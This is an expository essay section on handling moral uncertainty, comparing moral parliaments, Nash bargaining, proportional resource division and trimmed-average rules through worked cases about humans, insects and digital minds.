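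If the credence is only 5%, the human-only delegates can expect 950 units without a deal, so they won't accept 900. They might let the mixed option have some votes in exchange for ruling out the insect option. But any such deal that benefits them leaves the human option with more than half the votes, so the human option wins.

Delegates in the parliament have nothing to trade when there is only one decision between two options. Suppose the choice is between small conveniences for 1,000 humans, worth 10 units in total, and relief from suffering for a trillion insects, worth a billion units. The human option gets 80 votes and wins.

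The delegates can do better if they face this decision together with the original choice between the human and insect options. Without a deal, the human-only delegates can expect 80% of 1,010 units, or 808. Under a deal that gives humans the 1,000 units in one decision and insects relief in the other, that total rises to 1,000, and the other side's expected total rises from about 200 million to about a billion. When delegates can trade votes, the parliament's choices therefore reflect how much a decision matters according to each theory, compared with other decisions, without anyone having to compare stakes between theories.

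### Nash bargaining and the fallback

Several deals may be better for both sides than no deal, and Newberry and Ord don't say which one the delegates would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, test a formula that comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which is what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. An option's gain on a theory is its score minus the fallback's score. The delegates choose the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

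(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2)

among those that are no worse than the fallback on any theory. If we multiplied all of one theory's scores by ten, every product would grow by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. The formula therefore needs no exchange rate between theories.

Bargaining between theories needs a fallback, meaning an outcome that applies if they reach no agreement. When a company negotiates with a union, there is a fact about what would happen if the talks failed, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so the designer has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider each theory's worst available score, a lottery in which each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence, and an outside reference point such as doing nothing. The table applies these fallbacks to the doubtful-insects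 case and adds two in which one of the options is already going ahead.

| Fallback | Score if only humans count | Score if insects count too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst score | 0 | 1,000 | Mixed option |
| Nobody gets any help | 0 | 0 | Mixed option |
| The 80:20 lottery | 800 | 200,800 | Mixed option with 60% probability, human option with 40% |
| The human option goes ahead | 1,000 | 1,000 | Human option |
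| The insect option goes ahead | 0 | 1,000,000 | Insect option |

The lottery favours the human side because it counts the 80% credence twice, in the fallback and in the exponent. In the last two rows, the fallback already gives one side everything it wants, so that side has no reason to bargain. For the same reason, an institution that treated its current spending as the fallback would never move money away from a programme that was some theory's favourite.

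Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness but isn't immune to it. A theory with little credence can win if failing to agree would be terrible according to the other theory, because delegates desperate for an agreement bargain from a weak position. Suppose the credence that insects matter is only 1%, and that failing to agree would cost humans a million units and give insects a million. The human-only delegates then gain enormously from any of the three options and lose little, relative to that gain, by conceding the insect option, so the formula selects it.

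Threats can also favour the human-only delegates. Suppose credences are 80% and 20%, the lottery is the fallback, and someone adds an option that gives humans 1,001 units and takes 100 million from insects. It becomes the human-only delegates' favourite, so without a deal it has an 80% chance of winning. The delegates who count insects would lose so much under the lottery that the formula gives the human side its original option outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options that are worse than some other option on every theory when choosing the fallback, but that wouldn't exclude this one.

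The formula can also give a gamble the same score as a compromise. In the cheap-minds case, suppose the credence that digital minds matter is 50%. An even split of the 100 units of resources gives each theory the same expected score as a coin toss between giving everything to humans and giving everything to digital minds, so the products are equal. But the coin toss has a 50% chance of leaving humans with nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach, since people who want to split a donation between two causes usually wouldn't be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it.

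In an earlier version of the paper, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, and that the best reason to disagree is that bargaining resists fanaticism. The published version describes bargaining as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Dividing the resources

The simplest way to prevent one moral theory from determining how the whole budget is spent is to give each theory a share equal to its credence. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) observes that some large philanthropists already seem to allocate billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supports it.

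In the cheap-minds case, proportional division gives humans 51 of the 100 units if the credence that digital minds matter is 49%, and 49 units if it is 51%. Variance normalization would give humans all 100 units at the first credence and none at the second. Under proportional division, the humans' share doesn't depend on how efficient digital minds are, but it falls to zero as the decision-maker becomes certain that digital minds matter.

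Kaczmarek and colleagues describe three cases in which a simple split looks wrong. In the first, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which implies she should pay for fertility treatment so that more children are born, and anti-natalism, which implies she should pay for contraception so that fewer are. If she funds both equally, the effects cancel out and the split scores 0 on both theories. On both theories, malaria nets are a fairly good use of the money, scoring 3 compared with 10 for each theory's best option, so she should spend everything on nets.

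In the second case, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. The decision-maker has enough bricks to block one shaft fully. If she divides them between the shafts, all the animals die. She is equally torn between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's in this example, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it counts a quarter as much.

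| Option | Score on Singer's view | Score on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A and save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B and save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither and save some of each | 16 | 8 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks is the worst option on both views. A coin toss between the shafts would give expected scores of 15 and 7.5, so both sides prefer to block neither. On the scale used in the table, saving the canaries has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 12.5 to 12.

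In the third case, the decision-maker must either push a man in front of a trolley, which would save two people, or not push him, so there is nothing to divide between the theories. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues handle all three cases with Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the resources proportional to the credence in that theory. If the representatives can make a deal that benefits them all, Nash's formula selects the deal. Otherwise, each representative spends their share as their theory recommends. When the resources can't be divided, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in their theory.

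In the trolley case the theories have no deal to make, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing the man to his death. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest using the lottery only to calculate how likely each action would be, and then taking the most likely one, which here is not pushing. This resembles Bostrom's trick, and a theory with little credence then has no influence when no compromise exists.

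### Cutting off extreme scores

Besides bargaining, a decision-maker can keep a low-credence theory from dominating by using a common scale but ignoring the most extreme scores, as the trimmed average and the median do. To compare such rules, Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism formally. A group of theories dominates a decision if the rule gives the same ranking using only that group as it does using all the theories, but a different ranking using only the others. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the decision-maker starts with, it is possible to add a group of theories that has a total credence of at most k and dominates the decision.

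If two theories with equal credence disagree about two options, a third with 1% credence may settle the choice. Szabo and colleagues don't count that as fanaticism, because the third theory only breaks a tie and doesn't always determine the choice.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is provably k-fanatical for every k above zero. Maximin, which ranks options by the lowest score any theory gives them and ignores credence, is too. A trimmed average that discards up to a fraction k of credence at each end can't be dominated by theories whose total credence is k or less, but it can be dominated by theories with more. The median isn't k-fanatical for any k below one half.

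The insect option's victory in the doubtful-insects case counts as fanaticism only if 20% is a low credence, and Szabo and colleagues leave that cutoff open. They would probably prefer a trimmed average with a moderate k, because the median ignores every other theory once one theory has more than half the credence, however much is at stake.

With more than two theories, the median can favour a compromise. Suppose the decision-maker has 40% credence that only humans count, 35% that insects count in full, and 25% that insect welfare counts for a thousandth as much as human welfare.

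| Option | Only humans count (40%) | Insects count for a thousandth (25%) | Insects count in full (35%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human option | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mixed option | 900 | 1,700 | 800,900 | 1,700 |
| Insect option | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The mixed option wins because the middle theory determines every median. If there were a million times as many insects, the mixed option would still win as long as the middle theory discounted them a million times more steeply. With the same discount as before, the middle theory would favour the insect option, and the mixed option would lose.

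### A simulated parliament

Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool to show how much the choice of voting or bargaining rule matters. Users fill a parliament with worldviews, each with its own weights for things like animals, future people, pleasure, justice and risk. The software scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects on each worldview and divides a budget among them using the rule the user selects.

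In one test, the researchers used a 2019 community survey to model the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. Nine projects competed for money, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest worldview | Preventing catastrophes |
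| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mix, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace or Nash bargaining | The broadest mix |

The researchers chose the projects' default scores partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order, so the results are better evidence about the decision rules than about shrimp. They show that the same delegates can put all the money into one cause or spread it across several, depending on which rule they use.

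Another test took an imaginary campaign to raise public awareness of existential threats and increased its scale tenfold. The campaign did poorly at first, but after the change both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, while approval voting still didn't. This is compatible with the fact that multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten leaves the Nash result unchanged, because multiplying one project's benefits changes how that project compares with the others on every worldview that values it. A project that helps vast numbers of insects could gain support in the same way.

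### Seats for theories, not for beings

A parliament protects humans only if some delegates hold theories that protect humans. If every delegate accepts the total view and agrees that insects matter, they unanimously choose the insect option. In the cheap-minds case, such a parliament would give humans nothing. Giving seats to beings instead of theories would make this worse, since insects could fill most of the chamber, as they might on Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's imagined panel.

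Whether a doubt is moral or factual also matters here, as it does with normalization. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with a woman who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. They analyse this as a disagreement between two moral theories. But if she is a utilitarian who is unsure only about sentience, all her delegates hold the same theory and reach the same conclusion she did. To prevent this, the parliament's designer would have to give seats to factual views such as "insects feel nothing", and explain why ordinary factual doubts shouldn't get seats too.

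The seats can represent the views of a whole society instead of one person's credences. Szabo and Modgil note that AI researchers have used credences to represent the values of different groups in society. If each theory's seats reflect how many people accept it, insects are represented only through humans who care about them. Digital minds could have views of their own, and mass-producing them could then distort the parliament just as it would distort an election.

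Newberry and Ord point out that it makes no difference whether 90 utilitarian delegates belong to one party or to ten parties that agree about the choice. But it can matter if the parties disagree slightly. Suppose a human-only theory has 40 delegates, and three theories that favour insects have 20 each. Under each of these three theories, its own insect programme scores 10, the other two insect programmes score 9, and the human programme scores 0. If the delegates of all three vote for their own programmes, each group can expect a score of 5.6 from the lottery. If all 60 vote for one insect programme, the delegates of the other two theories can expect only 5.4, so they refuse. The human programme then wins with 40 votes, although theories with 60% of the credence rank it last. The 60 delegates would have voted together if they had known that the option with the most votes would win, but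 the method requires them to believe that a lottery will decide.

Under Nash's formula, splitting a theory into identical copies changes nothing, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence. But Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version without exponents, since the fallback already reflects credence. In the doubtful-insects case, their version selects the mixed option when each theory has one representative. If the human-only theory had seven identical representatives who shared its 80% credence, their version would instead produce a lottery with a 53% chance of the human option. The rule of choosing the most likely option would then select the human option.

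Trimmed averages have a related problem, because Szabo and colleagues' formula discards only whole theories. If it can discard at most 10% of credence at each end, a theory with 12% credence keeps all its influence, however extreme its scores. If the same theory is split into two variants with 6% each, the formula can discard one of them.

### Setting the agenda

Delegates can trade votes only on decisions that reach the parliament together, so whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash bargaining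 solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she takes them together, the solution is to let the two die and donate to prevent extinction, which scores 9 on both.

Newberry and Ord accept that making decisions separately can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series, and that a parliament can produce the same kind of cycle as narrow normalization. Settling every future decision at once would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to take together.

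Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more definite answer, which is that the options should be all the plans the decision-maker can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation at the same time, so she should treat them as one choice. This works fairly well for a person, who can't settle a lifetime of choices in one sitting. An automated system might commit to far longer plans. Its choices about humans and insects could then change when someone gave it more computing power, even if its moral credences and the facts stayed the same.
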